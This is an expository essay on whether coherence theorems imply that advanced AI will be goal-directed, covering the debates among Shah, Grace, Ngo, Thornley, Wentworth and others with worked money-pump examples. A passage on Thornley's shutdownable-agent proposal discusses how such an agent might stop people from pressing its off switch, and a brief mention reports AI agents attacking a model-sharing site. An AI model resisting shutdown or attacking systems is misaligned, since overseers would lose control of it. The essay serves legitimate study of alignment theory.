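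These proofs about random goals are informative about real systems only if real goals resemble random ones, and a system's coherence does not show that they do. Tarsney offers no argument for the resemblance and says that AI systems may have values that make them uninterested in power. Gallow assumes it only for the sake of argument. He thinks it fair to object that an AI trained for a particular task is more likely to want to perform that task than to have any of the countless other possible desires.

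## The answer that training and competition push systems towards coherence

Randomly drawn goals are a poor guide to an AI that people have built for a purpose. In her reply to Shah, which AI Impacts published in March 2021, Katja Grace starts with a system that already has some preferences, possibly muddled ones, and asks how it will change. She accepts that every behavior maximizes some utility function, and she does not exclude any of these functions. She argues that a system with conflicting preferences is under pressure to sort them out, and that doing so will usually make it more goal-directed.

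### Looking coherent and being coherent

Grace first objects that Shah argues about logical implication, whereas a forecast needs only probability. A loaded die can still land on any number, so nobody can deduce the next roll, but a gambler who knows how it is loaded can win money. Likewise, coherence could make some behaviors much more common even though, as Shah's construction proves, it doesn't rule any out by itself.

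Someone could object that coherence doesn't favor any particular behavior, because if every system already maximizes something, none has a reason to change. Grace replies that a system can look coherent from outside without being coherent, because coherence arguments apply to behavior together with the preferences and beliefs behind it. A creature twitching on the ground may want exactly those twitches, or it may have several conflicting urges. If its urges conflict and it can notice and correct this, its behavior will change.

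Her more realistic example is an assistant program that arranges a gym membership for its owner.

| Step | What the program agrees to | Price per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | basic membership | $5 |
| 2 | an upgrade that adds morning classes | $7 |
| 3 | a discount for using the gym only in the evening | $6 |

The owner now pays a dollar a week more than at step 1 for a membership that is no better. The program may still be coherent if it likes agreeing to things or enjoys talking to the gym's sales program, because then it got what it wanted. But suppose it only wants its owner to have a good membership and plenty of money. At step 2 it treated the morning classes as worth at least $2 a week, and at step 3 it gave them up for $1. No single value fits both decisions, and the inconsistency costs the owner $52 a year. By its own standards the program has a reason to change its preferences, and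 its owner has a reason to change them too.

This assumes that a machine has preferences apart from what it does, which people who define preferences by behavior would deny. Grace compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit and talk. The other couple is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars behave identically for now, but the second is more likely to drive off once the argument ends. The conflict in the second car is real, and an observer who knew about it would make better predictions, though Dreier may be right that choices alone can never prove anyone's preferences intransitive.

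### Three sources of pressure

Money-pump proofs show that incoherent systems can be exploited, but a system becomes more coherent only if something responds to the losses. Grace names three ways this could happen. The system might correct itself, as Omohundro expected. Its designers, or a selection process that favors success, might make it more coherent. Or coherent systems might have an advantage in competition with incoherent ones. She examines only self-correction and expects the other two to be similar, though she says she hasn't thought them through.

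One important difference is whose losses count. In another of Grace's examples, an AI values red balls more on Tuesdays than on other days, and it has no reason to correct this. But suppose its owner turns down a red ball at $13 and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The owner and the AI together have wasted $2, and the owner will want to change the AI even though its preferences are consistent.

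Designers therefore push a system towards what they want. In its April summary of the argument, AI Impacts acknowledges that it is less clear in this case whether coherence adds anything to the designers' ordinary wish for an AI that shares their preferences. Grace thinks competition probably pushes even systems without preferences to value the resources they need to survive consistently. Only self-correction relies on the system's own standards, as the money pump argument does.

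### From coherence to goals

If a coherent system can behave in any way at all, then becoming more coherent could in principle lead anywhere. Grace offers four hypotheses about where it usually leads:

1. A reformed system will resemble the system it started as, with fewer conflicts.
2. Coherent strategies waste less, and waste gets in the way of steering the world, so coherent systems steer it more forcefully on average.
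3. Because a reformed system keeps roughly the same aims and wastes less, each individual system will generally become more goal-directed, and not just the average one.
4. Reform will rarely produce a system without goals, such as the twitching robot.

For the first hypothesis, Grace imagines a creature that is indifferent to trading a red ball at any price from 10 to 15 blue balls. It could buy one for 15 and sell it for 10, losing five blue balls without minding either trade. She expects such a creature to settle on a price, such as 12, rather than develop a craving for one exact sequence of trades or a wish to ride a dolphin.

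A company that rotates through three chief executives illustrates the second hypothesis. One spends a week expanding into textiles, and the next spends a week cutting everything outside the main business. Even if they never try to thwart each other, the company achieves less than it would under any one of them.

The third hypothesis depends on the first, because reform makes a system more goal-directed only if the system keeps roughly the aims it had. In a world full of balls but without dolphins, a creature with a perfectly consistent desire to ride a dolphin might be much less goal-directed than a muddled collector of balls. On the fourth hypothesis, Grace thinks that real AI systems with anything like preferences will probably start out caring about ordinary things, such as money, points and clicks, and will become shrewder about getting them.

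These hypotheses are plausible, but the goals in them come from the AI's starting point. If an AI began with a muddled concern for keeping promises, the same reasoning would lead it to keep them more consistently, which need not involve gathering resources. Reform can also be narrower than Grace suggests. One reader pointed out in the LessWrong discussion of the AI Impacts essay that a creature might avoid a particular money pump with a simple trick, which would relieve the pressure for wider change. The gym program, for example, could refuse every offer after the first.

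Another reader thought biology was evidence against the more alarming forms of goal-directedness. People pursue many goals at once and often settle for less than the maximum of each, and single-minded conditions such as obsession and addiction have not become dominant. This is some evidence about what evolution favors, but it is weaker evidence about coherence, because a utility function can reward a balance among many goals.

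### How strong the pressure is

Grace does not conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. The April summary lists roughly what has to be true before the risk of loss makes a system reform itself:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The likely loss is large enough to be worth its attention.
- The prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent.
- It is able to alter its own preferences.

The third condition isn't obviously met. After losing three coins to the money pump, the agent that traded fruit could decide that its preferences are faulty. But it approved of all three trades, so it could also decide that the loss must have been good. Grace says in a footnote that she isn't sure an incoherent creature should, by its own lights, want to reform, but she assumes it does for the sake of the argument. She guesses that such creatures often do.

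According to the summary, the pressure towards coherence is, for all anyone knows, so weak that it is often irrelevant. People have existed for hundreds of thousands of years and still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox. Grace doesn't treat this as strong evidence about AI, because computers have quickly done things that took biological and cultural evolution a very long time, and how easily a system becomes more coherent depends on its mechanisms for changing itself. There may also have been pressure on people to seem inconsistent, since hypocrisy can benefit a social animal.

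*Contra "Strong Coherence"* asks people who expect very coherent AI for direct evidence that systems become more coherent with longer training or greater scale. It also asks why animals, people and large AI models operating in rich environments are not strongly coherent already, though it labels its own doubts as speculation. A participant in another discussion added that what people do to become more capable differs from what would make them more coherent, and sometimes seems to conflict with it. These points count against treating coherence as a reliable by-product of intelligence, but they don't disprove Grace's claim, which is about a pressure that other pressures can outweigh.

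### What Grace and Shah agreed on

Shah replied that Grace was mistaken about the view he opposed. He thought the argument worked fine if someone assumes that an agent cares about things, and that those things are probably simple. But then goal-directedness is an assumption, and the argument only draws out its consequences. He was objecting only to arguments that start from superintelligence alone, which he said he used to hear fairly often.

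On balance, he expected superintelligent AI to care about things, but he didn't think this was obvious, because it seemed to depend on how people built the system. A superintelligent expert system, meaning a program that reasons from a store of expert knowledge, might not care about anything. In 2021 he also questioned whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything.

Grace then separated two degrees of having goals. A system has goals weakly if it has some drive towards something, at least sometimes. It has them strongly if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively, as an expected utility maximizer does. She restated the whole argument in these terms:

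1. There will be superintelligent machines.
2. They will have goals weakly, for reasons that need separate arguments.
3. Anything that has goals weakly has a reason to become an expected utility maximizer, and so to have them strongly.
4. So there will be superintelligent machines that have goals strongly.

Shah confirmed that he disputed step 2 and accepted that the argument made sense where step 2 held. Neither he nor Grace knew how strong the pressure in step 3 would be. Grace pictured goal-directedness as a matter of degree, with probably no pressure on a system that has no goals. The pressure might become substantial as soon as a system was slightly goal-directed, or it might stay weak until the system was close to maximally goal-directed. Shah agreed with this picture and also approved the April summary in which Grace wrote it up.

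Much of the dispute came from the word "imply" in Shah's original title, which said that coherence arguments do not "imply" goal-directed behavior. Rob Bensinger, another participant, pointed out that "imply" usually suggests probability in ordinary English but means strict deduction in mathematics, and he suggested "entail" instead. The post is now titled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*.

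### Ngo's health points

Ngo was not satisfied with this agreement. He said that neither he nor anyone else knew what it meant for a real agent to be an expected utility maximizer. He didn't think step 3 was false, but a stronger argument that AI will become such a maximizer would not help until someone explained what that involves.

Grace had tried to avoid the triviality objection by looking inside the system. But she suggested in a footnote that the internal features that count as preferences are whatever tends to produce actions favoring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo pointed out that this also defines preferences by behavior, so Shah's objection still applies. He sympathized with Grace, because cognitive science doesn't yet offer anything better.

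He compared expected utility to health points in a video game. A character dies when its health points reach zero, and someone could prove theorems about these games, for example that having more points is always good. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they have health points, or to treat a theorem about health points as medical knowledge.

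Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, liked the analogy but used it to argue the opposite. He imagined a proof that a rational doctor deciding which patients to treat first would act as if everyone had health points, and that similar injuries take similar numbers of points from different people. He argued that this would be a great advance even if nobody could define "damage". Ngo agreed that it might help doctors set priorities, much as utilities help economists, but he worried about an engineer trying to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible. Health points don't describe cells, tissues or metabolism, and he thought utilities were equally unhelpful for reasoning about how to design an AGI.

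Adam Shimi, another participant, hoped to rescue utility functions by allowing only those that make sense given how a system thinks. Ngo replied that researchers in symbolic AI, the older approach of programming knowledge as explicit symbols, had also tried to translate a mind's concepts into mathematics, and had failed badly. He admitted that the comparison was loose.

Ngo's objection does the most damage to the argument from self-correction, because a system can't repair conflicts among its preferences unless something counts as a preference. It does less damage to the argument from selection, because if training penalizes wasted money, people can predict that the gym program will waste less even if they haven't settled what it wants.

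*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) offers a vocabulary that suits this kind of prediction. Following earlier work on AI motivations, it defines a cognitive pattern as a computation inside an AI that influences its actions, such as one that makes a robot grab trash when it sees some near the center of its view. Patterns gain or lose influence through selection. The gym program might have one pattern that buys upgrades and another that accepts discounts, and training that penalized the extra dollar would weaken one or both. This explanation does not require the program to rank every possible outcome. It partly meets Ngo's demand for an account of what is inside the system, but does so by giving up the claim that the system becomes an expected utility maximizer.

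### Theorems about agents that already have goals

Some readers thought the argument had always assumed an agent with goals. During LessWrong's review of 2018 posts, one reviewer accepted Shah's main point but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed otherwise. On this reading, Yudkowsky claimed that if an agent is goal-directed, it must be an expected utility maximizer, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying it.

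This fits Yudkowsky's essay, in which every example begins with someone who wants something definite. A similar doubt arose over *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), an essay critical of his record that used his coherence arguments as an example against him. After Shah and another reader commented, its author became aware of a more favorable interpretation and wrote that he would add caveats to the example or remove it.

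The conditional reading makes the argument more defensible but less useful for forecasting. The reviewer admitted that knowing a goal-directed agent maximizes expected utility "doesn't buy us much", because without further restrictions the claim is vacuous, as Shah had said. The reviewer's preferred model of a learning agent didn't look like expected utility maximization. The reviewer concluded that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from the wrong assumptions for studying goal-directed behavior, and that researchers should look for better ones.

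The reviewer still expected goal-directed AI to matter, for reasons unrelated to the theorem. People may need powerful AI to defend them against other, badly aligned AI. Such a defense would require sophisticated long-term plans in the physical world, and producing such plans is goal-directed almost by definition. A system might also develop goals that nobody designed into it.

Shah answered that being able to plan doesn't by itself give a system the drives. An AI could find plans that would get people what they want if a person carried them out, as Google Maps does with routes. The reviewer thought Google Maps was the wrong comparison because it works only within a model its makers supplied, whereas a generally intelligent system builds its own model of the world and would discover from it that resources are useful. The reviewer added that people who follow a plan they can't understand become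 extensions of the machine. By this stage the two were arguing about planning and general intelligence, and neither was appealing to a coherence theorem.

### The 2026 exchange about reinforcement learning

The argument returned in the second half of 2026, when a defender of the coherence argument wrote under Shah's post that Shah had completely missed how it works. The defender argued that in almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes, an AI that runs in circles gets a worse grade. Evolution similarly penalizes such behavior in animals, which is why most of them behave in daily life as if they had ranked desires. An AI could in theory have an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but training would eliminate it. The defender cited the July 2026 attack by AI agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as an example of such consistency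 in practice. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) criticizes explanations of that attack that rely on instrumental convergence, and suspects that nobody can define that idea satisfactorily.

A small calculation shows how training removes a circular preference. Suppose a program either accepts all three of the fruit trader's offers, with probability p, or refuses them all. It starts with an apple and 10 coins, and its reward is the number of coins it has at the end, so it gets 7 for accepting and 10 for refusing. A simple form of reinforcement learning sets p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and adjusts the number θ after each attempt. With a learning rate of 0.1, the average adjustment is

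0.1 × p(1 − p) × (7 − 10).

If p starts at 0.5, the first adjustment is −0.075 on average, which lowers p to about 0.48. Further training pushes it towards zero.

The result depends on what the training rewards. If a broker who earns commissions trains the same program with a reward of 3 for accepting a trade and 0 for refusing, the average adjustment is +0.075, and the program learns to trade in circles. A program trained to imitate a person who trades in circles would also learn to do so. The defender's claim therefore holds only if training grades later outcomes, as the defender specifies, and those outcomes include something that circling wastes.

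The program that has learned to refuse still maximizes a utility function, one that assigns 1 to its new behavior and 0 to anything else. So training doesn't refute Shah's construction, but it does make one behavior more likely than another, which was Grace's point about probability. Predicting the behavior requires knowing what the training rewards.

Someone replying to the defender made this premise explicit. They said that reinforcement learning was a perfectly good explanation of why an AI would care about outcomes, and that developers were already training AI this way, especially with rewards for answers that a computer can check. But the defender had added a premise that Shah said was missing, and had not shown that the argument works without one.

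Once both sides name training as a premise, they agree on most of the substance. Years earlier, Shah had told another commenter that, given a reason of this kind, he already accepted the argument for goal-directed behavior and had no further interest in the twitching robot. The 2026 reply expresses a very strong default expectation that powerful AI would care almost exclusively about outcomes.

The participants still disagree about what "coherence" means. One called the title of Shah's post false and said it had misled many people, although the post made a valid point. Another defended the title. Yudkowsky's essay assumes an agent that skillfully satisfies its own preferences, whatever they are, and it doesn't follow from that assumption that the preferences concern the future. If "coherent" instead means effective at bringing about future outcomes, coherent agents are goal-directed, but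 partly by definition.

The other disagreement, which matters more for AI safety, is about how thoroughly training removes preferences about anything besides outcomes. The defender expected reinforcement learning to eliminate preferences for circular histories. The respondent pointed out that no theorem guarantees that an AI will care only about outcomes, and considered this an important opportunity for alignment research. Training works against a preference only if acting on it lowers the reward. Going in circles costs the trader coins, but telling the truth while trading might not, and if the people grading the AI penalize lies, training would strengthen a preference for honesty. An AI could then care about how it reaches an outcome as well as about the outcome itself. Another participant thought the coherence argument would start to fail for such an AI only where its preferences about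 its immediate actions outweighed its preferences about everything those actions lead to.

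## Whether a competent agent needs a utility function at all

The disputes over circular trips and twitching robots left one step alone: if an agent never defeats its own purposes, some expected utility function will fit its choices. Shah complained only that such a function fits every other agent too. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the step itself. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he sets out the coherence argument in this way:

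1. There are theorems showing that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it acts as an expected utility maximizer.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not choose dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will act as an expected utility maximizer.

Thornley says the first premise is false. Writers on AI safety had been repeating it for about fifteen years, and he thinks anyone could have found the mistake by looking up the theorems.

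### What the theorems cover

| Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An expected utility function fits an agent's preferences if and only if they satisfy the four axioms |
| Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Similar results from other sets of axioms; Savage also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences |
| Dutch book arguments | A bookmaker can sell an agent bets that guarantee a loss if and only if its beliefs break the rules of probability |
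| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities |
| Complete class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero |

The theorems of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey, like that of von Neumann and Morgenstern, prove nothing about losses. Dutch book arguments do concern losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, and an agent whose beliefs satisfy those constraints can still have any preferences.

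The complete class theorem comes closest to the first premise, and Yudkowsky had pointed readers to it for the real argument. Suppose a walker doesn't know whether it will rain. Taking a good umbrella is worth 3 in any weather, taking a broken one is worth 2 in any weather, and taking none is worth 0 in rain and 5 in sunshine. The good umbrella is best if the chance of rain is above 40%, and no umbrella is best if it is below 40%. The broken umbrella isn't best at any probability, and it is the only dominated option.

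But those values are already utilities, and an agent has them only if it can compare all the possible results. The proof represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are its utilities in different circumstances, so it assumes from the start that the agent has a single scale. Thornley and Shah agree that the theorem gives the desired result for an agent whose preferences are already complete and transitive. But nobody had shown that a capable agent's preferences must be complete.

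### Indifference and preferential gaps

Completeness can seem too obvious to need an argument. An agent offered X or Y has to do something, and if it sometimes takes X and sometimes Y, it is presumably indifferent between them.

Thornley replies that there are two ways to lack a preference. One is indifference, which any improvement to either option breaks. Someone indifferent between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills will prefer one of them once it gets an eleventh bill. The other is what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which can survive an improvement. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. No utility function fits this gap, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar, although the person prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.

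A trader can try to exploit this gap in the agent's preferences. Let A be the egg, A− the egg less a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A, and the trader offers B in exchange. The agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer A to B. The trader then offers A− for B, and the agent may accept again. It now has the egg it started with and one dollar less.

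The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997. Unlike the pump with three fruits, it works only if the agent happens to choose badly, because the agent could refuse either trade without going against any preference. Thornley proposes a rule to prevent the bad choice, under which the agent never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Once the agent has given up A for B, the rule forbids A−, so the agent keeps the album.

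Thornley also shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent gives up the egg to reach a choice between P and Q. It would do so only if at least one of them isn't worse than the egg. The rule could make it act against its preferences only by forbidding P because P is worse than the egg, leaving only Q, which the agent likes less than P. But then Q would also be worse than the egg, and the agent would have kept the egg.

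Gustafsson has a stronger money-pump argument for completeness, in which the agent's preferences do compel it to lose. The argument assumes that what an agent should choose now depends only on what it can still reach, not on what it has turned down. That may be a sound principle of rationality, but as a prediction about AI it fails for any system that follows Thornley's rule. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so a gap in the agent's preferences also weakens them.

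### What the rule costs

An agent that follows the rule has to remember what it has turned down. One reader of Thornley's post asked whether the agent could put that memory to better use. The reader also doubted that the rule would help among rivals who ignore property rights, since a sheep can't stop a clever wolf from eating it by refusing.

The rule also narrows the agent's later choices. If the agent turns down the album to keep the egg, it can't later accept the album minus a dollar, so it acts as if it preferred the egg to the album minus a dollar. It may still have no preference between the egg and the album itself. Thornley accepts that an agent that had made enough varied choices would have to act as if its preferences were complete, but he says this might take a very long time or never happen.

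Another reader found a case where the original rule fails. Suppose an agent turns down $10 for a lottery ticket, the ticket loses, and a stranger then offers $9 for it. The losing ticket and the $9 are both worse than the $10 the agent turned down, so the rule forbids choosing either. Thornley amended the rule to apply only if no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned the better option down, which lets the agent take the $9.

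A harder case involves an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Its preferences are intransitive but not circular. If it picks C over A, a trader can charge it a penny to move up to B and another to move up to A. An agent that foresees these trades takes A at the start. If A costs a penny at the start, the agent will still pay, because losing one penny is better than losing two. Without the later trades, it would sometimes have taken C for free, so it is paying to have fewer options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but pointed out that the agent never ends up with something worse, by its own preferences, than it could have had. He had also become less sure that a real AI would know its future trades, and without that knowledge the money pump works.

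### The quarrel over the title

Many of the first replies were about Thornley's title. One reader said that coherence theorems obviously exist, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is a theorem and bears on coherence. The reader compared the post to an essay called "There are no voting impossibility theorems" whose author merely doubts those theorems' assumptions. Others preferred Yudkowsky's looser definition, under which a coherence theorem links not harming yourself in some way to being consistent in some way.

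Thornley was happy for people to use the name as they liked. He answered that, whichever definition they choose, either the first premise of the coherence argument is false or that premise no longer supports the conclusion. This seems right about the argument as he states it. The title matters much less than whether capable agents will have complete preferences.

One critic tried to construct the missing money pump by arguing that if an agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a losing cycle, and the agent won't object. But an agent following Thornley's rule would refuse the last swap. The critic then compared such agents to rocks, which also can't lose anything because they want nothing. Thornley replied that a rock is a poor comparison because it can be described as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences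 complete. However powerful his agent is, it can still have no preference between the egg and the album without being indifferent between them.

Other readers argued that decision theory is about behavior, so an agent that remembers its past choices and sticks to them acts as if it had complete preferences, whatever happens inside it. Thornley replied that nobody can tell whether trading in a circle is wasteful without knowing what the agent cares about, so anyone making the coherence argument must first say what that is. Ngo's traveler example makes the same point. Once the agent's concerns are specified, an observer can detect gaps in its preferences from its behavior, by adding a dollar to one option and watching whether its choices change.

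One objector asked for an example of a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Another reader suggested three: a system that would need too many resources to compare everything, one that learned its values from people and copied the gaps in them, and one that does nothing when a situation is unlike its training. None of these is far-fetched, though a defender could call the first two unfinished rather than stable.

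### Subagents and the pizza contract

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, questioned completeness four years before Thornley. In his 2019 essay *Why Subagents?*, he describes an agent that never trades anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. Nobody can exploit this agent, and no utility function over toppings fits it. Wentworth suggested modeling it as a committee of utility maximizers, each with a veto, which is roughly how a financial market works.

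Nate Soares then persuaded him that he was wrong. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that the members of the committee can all do better by signing a contract, and that the contract completes the committee's preferences. David and John share a pizza, and their utilities are as follows:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
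| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy last and David ranks it first. Suppose that on a third of evenings they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers to swap it for anchovy. On the other evenings they have anchovy and someone offers to swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first trade and David vetoes the second.

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
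|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their vetoes | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| Neither vetoes | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| John never vetoes, David does half the time | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

David gains nothing if both give up their vetoes completely. If he instead gives up his veto at random half the time, they eat anchovy as often as before, pepperoni replaces mushroom, and both are better off. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a version of this trick works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. An agent with such gaps in its preferences therefore has a reason to commit itself in advance, and it will keep doing so until a utility function describes them.

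They present this as a sketch of a proof. It assumes the members agree about which offers are likely. One commenter added that the trades must also come up repeatedly and be reversible. For example, if John and David can't both survive, neither will trade his life for the other's, and no later trade could make up the loss.

Thornley replied that the committee loses out only because its members veto each trade without looking ahead. His alternative rule, Caprice, rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on every member's scale and better on at least one, and lets the agent choose freely among the rest. If an agent holding mushroom foresees that it can swap for anchovy and then for pepperoni, it won't keep the mushroom, because both members prefer pepperoni. It will swap for anchovy, and may then stop there or go on to pepperoni. Either way, it avoids the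 committee's loss and keeps the gaps in its preferences.

Wentworth objected that an agent can plan ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley extended the rule by having the agent treat an uncertain future as a lottery. He argued that an agent unaware of a missed opportunity has no reason to change its preferences because of it. He granted that a far-sighted designer, or a training process, might give complete preferences to an agent that doesn't look ahead. That argument resembles Grace's, except that the pressure comes from outside the agent instead of from its own wish to reform. Thornley added that designers could use the same power to keep preferences incomplete.

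Thornley had a practical reason to want capable agents to keep gaps in their preferences. He hopes to build an AI that lets people shut it down, by giving it such a gap between futures in which someone presses the off switch and futures in which nobody does. The plan fails if capable agents close their gaps.

### How much of the gap survives

Sami Petersen defended the proposal in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under his rule, the agent considers the plans it now finds acceptable and discards any that was worse than another of them at an earlier point. He proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The proofs cover decision problems of any size, which partly answers Wentworth's worry that small examples had made incompleteness look safer than it is.

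Petersen then asks whether such an agent's preferences gradually become complete anyway, a process he calls trammelling. He argues that they do not when the agent knows what choices may lie ahead. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards either. Once it is walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will stop, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay.

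Trammelling can happen when options appear that the agent had never considered, but Petersen identifies a limit to it. If the options fall into groups, with every option comparable to the others in its group and to none outside it, the agent's choice among the groups' best options always stays arbitrary. For example, if one group contains eggs with various sums of money and another contains albums with various sums, the agent may come to treat some options in one group as better than some in the other, but it will never have a settled preference between the best egg option and the best album option.

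A critic replied that this moves the problem to the start, when the agent picks a plan. From then on, the agent behaves as if its preferences were complete. If the off switch stays unpressed in that plan, the agent might stop people from pressing it, even though it could have picked another plan.

The critic's point agrees with a weaker coherence result proposed by a reader of Thornley's post, which says that an agent with incomplete but transitive preferences behaves as if it picked one of several utility functions at random and then followed it throughout. Thornley said this roughly matched a known theorem. Incomplete preferences therefore make the agent harder to predict beforehand, because nobody knows which utility function its behavior will fit, but they are much weaker evidence that it will behave unlike a utility maximizer afterwards.

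Gaps in an agent's preferences also cause trouble with risk. Suppose a coin flip has put the egg in one of two boxes and the album in the other, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. The left box offers the same chances of the same prizes, plus a dollar, so it looks better. But if the agent could see inside, it would be choosing between the egg plus a dollar and the album, or between the album plus a dollar and the egg, and it would have no preference in either case. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that rationality requires preferring the left box. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of options can't satisfy both the independence axiom and the principle that a better gamble must have at least one possible outcome that is better than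 some possible outcome of the other. An agent with gaps therefore has to give up some principle that an agent with complete preferences can keep, though neither result shows that it can be money-pumped.

### A theorem about final states

Wentworth and Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) proves a small theorem of the kind Thornley had said was missing, though about a different property. The theorem concerns an agent in a world without chance. At each step, the agent's state S[t] and action A[t] together determine its next state. Only the state at the final time T has any value.

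Suppose a robot can move between three rooms at every step, and its policy is to stay where it is. If it starts in the red room, it ends there even though it could have ended in the green one, so the policy is optimal only if red is worth at least as much as green. Starting in the green room likewise requires green to be worth at least as much as red. The same reasoning applies to every pair, so the policy can be optimal only if all three rooms have equal value.

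The general proof works backwards from the final values. The value of a state at time t is the highest value the agent can reach from it:

V(S, t) = the highest V(S′, t + 1) among the states S′ it can reach next.

If the agent can reach either of two final states and sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, the two must be equal in value. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a policy is consistent only with all final states having equal value if and only if a chain of such reversals links them all. With small changes, the result also covers nearly optimal policies.

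The theorem doesn't rely on traders or money pumps, and it answers the triviality objection by specifying in advance what the agent's values are about. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that if rewards were allowed at earlier steps, every policy would be optimal for some choice of rewards. They also call the theorem a toy because it leaves out uncertainty and gives the agent no memory apart from the state of the world.

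Wentworth and Lorell's standard of coherence doesn't settle the dispute about completeness, as a version of the egg and album example shows. Suppose an agent prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them, and one trade remains. If it holds A−, it can keep it or take B. If it holds B, it can keep it or take A or A−. If it holds A, it can keep it or take either of the others. The agent always keeps what it has. Its choice between A− and B therefore depends on which it already holds, and so does its choice between A and B, so a utility function fits these choices only if it gives all three options the same value. Yet the agent never passes up anything it prefers, because it can't get A when it holds A−. It is incoherent by Wentworth and Lorell's standard, which is based only on choices, but it has not chosen a dominated option by Thornley's, which starts from the agent's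 preferences.

One reader of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* agreed that an agent maximizing values over final states would be more alarming than one maximizing just anything, but asked why anyone should expect a superintelligence to be the first kind. Wentworth and Lorell answer that coherence has consequences when an agent's long-range aims dominate its short-range ones. Whether an AI has such aims depends on how people build and train it.

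### Whether coherence is worth its price

The other premise of the coherence argument, that advanced AI won't choose dominated strategies, has had less attention. The philosopher Adam Bales examines it in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025). He accepts that designers, competition and AI systems themselves will do much to make AI capable, but he doubts that they will remove every exploitable preference.

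Companies are under heavy pressure to decide well, and many of their boards vote by majority. Suppose that on a board of three, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director's preferences can be consistent even though the board's are circular. Companies still vote this way, presumably because circular preferences rarely do much harm or because voting has other advantages.

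Bales thinks protection from money pumps is worth less than it seems. An agent with inconsistent preferences loses nothing to a money pump if nobody runs one, and consistent preferences don't stop people from exploiting an AI by lying to it or by knowing more than it does about the stock market.

He also lists several drawbacks of becoming more consistent. The effort could go into something else, such as understanding finance better. Maximizing expected utility over detailed descriptions of the world takes more computation than any real system can manage, so a system must simplify its picture of the world or approximate the calculation. And an AI with circular preferences might not want a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor that prefers A to C will give up resources to get A when the original AI would rather have C.

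That last drawback bears on Omohundro's prediction that a system will repair itself. Any repair to circular preferences gives up something the system now prefers, so the system has reasons both for and against the repair. Bales concludes that these pressures will probably bring AI closer to expected utility maximization than it would otherwise be, mostly in situations it often meets, though perhaps not very close. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) offers some early support for a partial trend, citing tests in which language models widely violated the axioms but did so less when they reasoned for longer.

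*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2024 paper by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, also argues from the limits of computation. A system with limited time has to decide which comparisons are worth making, and it may have good reason to leave many of its preferences unsettled. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further than the graphics programmer's earlier complaint about computing time, because they deny that a rational agent needs a complete ranking.

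Around the end of 2018, the computer scientist Peter Eckersley went further and argued that designers should avoid utility functions. He relied on impossibility theorems from population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist and have better or worse lives. These theorems show that no single ranking of such outcomes can respect several strong moral intuitions at once. Eckersley concluded that systems making life-and-death decisions should work with uncertain or partial rankings. Like Loosemore's swarm of weak constraints, this is a proposal for how to build an AGI, so it would still apply even if every capable agent's behavior happened to fit some utility function. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, though, a system built to Eckersley's plan would have a reason to fill in the missing comparisons, and its designers would need some way to stop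 it.

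## What trained AI systems show

Shah's construction can fit a utility function to any behavior after it has been observed, so no record of behavior could show that a system lacks one. An experiment can still test whether a system maximizes a particular short utility function over outcomes. The experimenter writes down the function and works out what a system maximizing it would do in a new situation before observing the system there. If the system does something else, the function doesn't describe its behavior.

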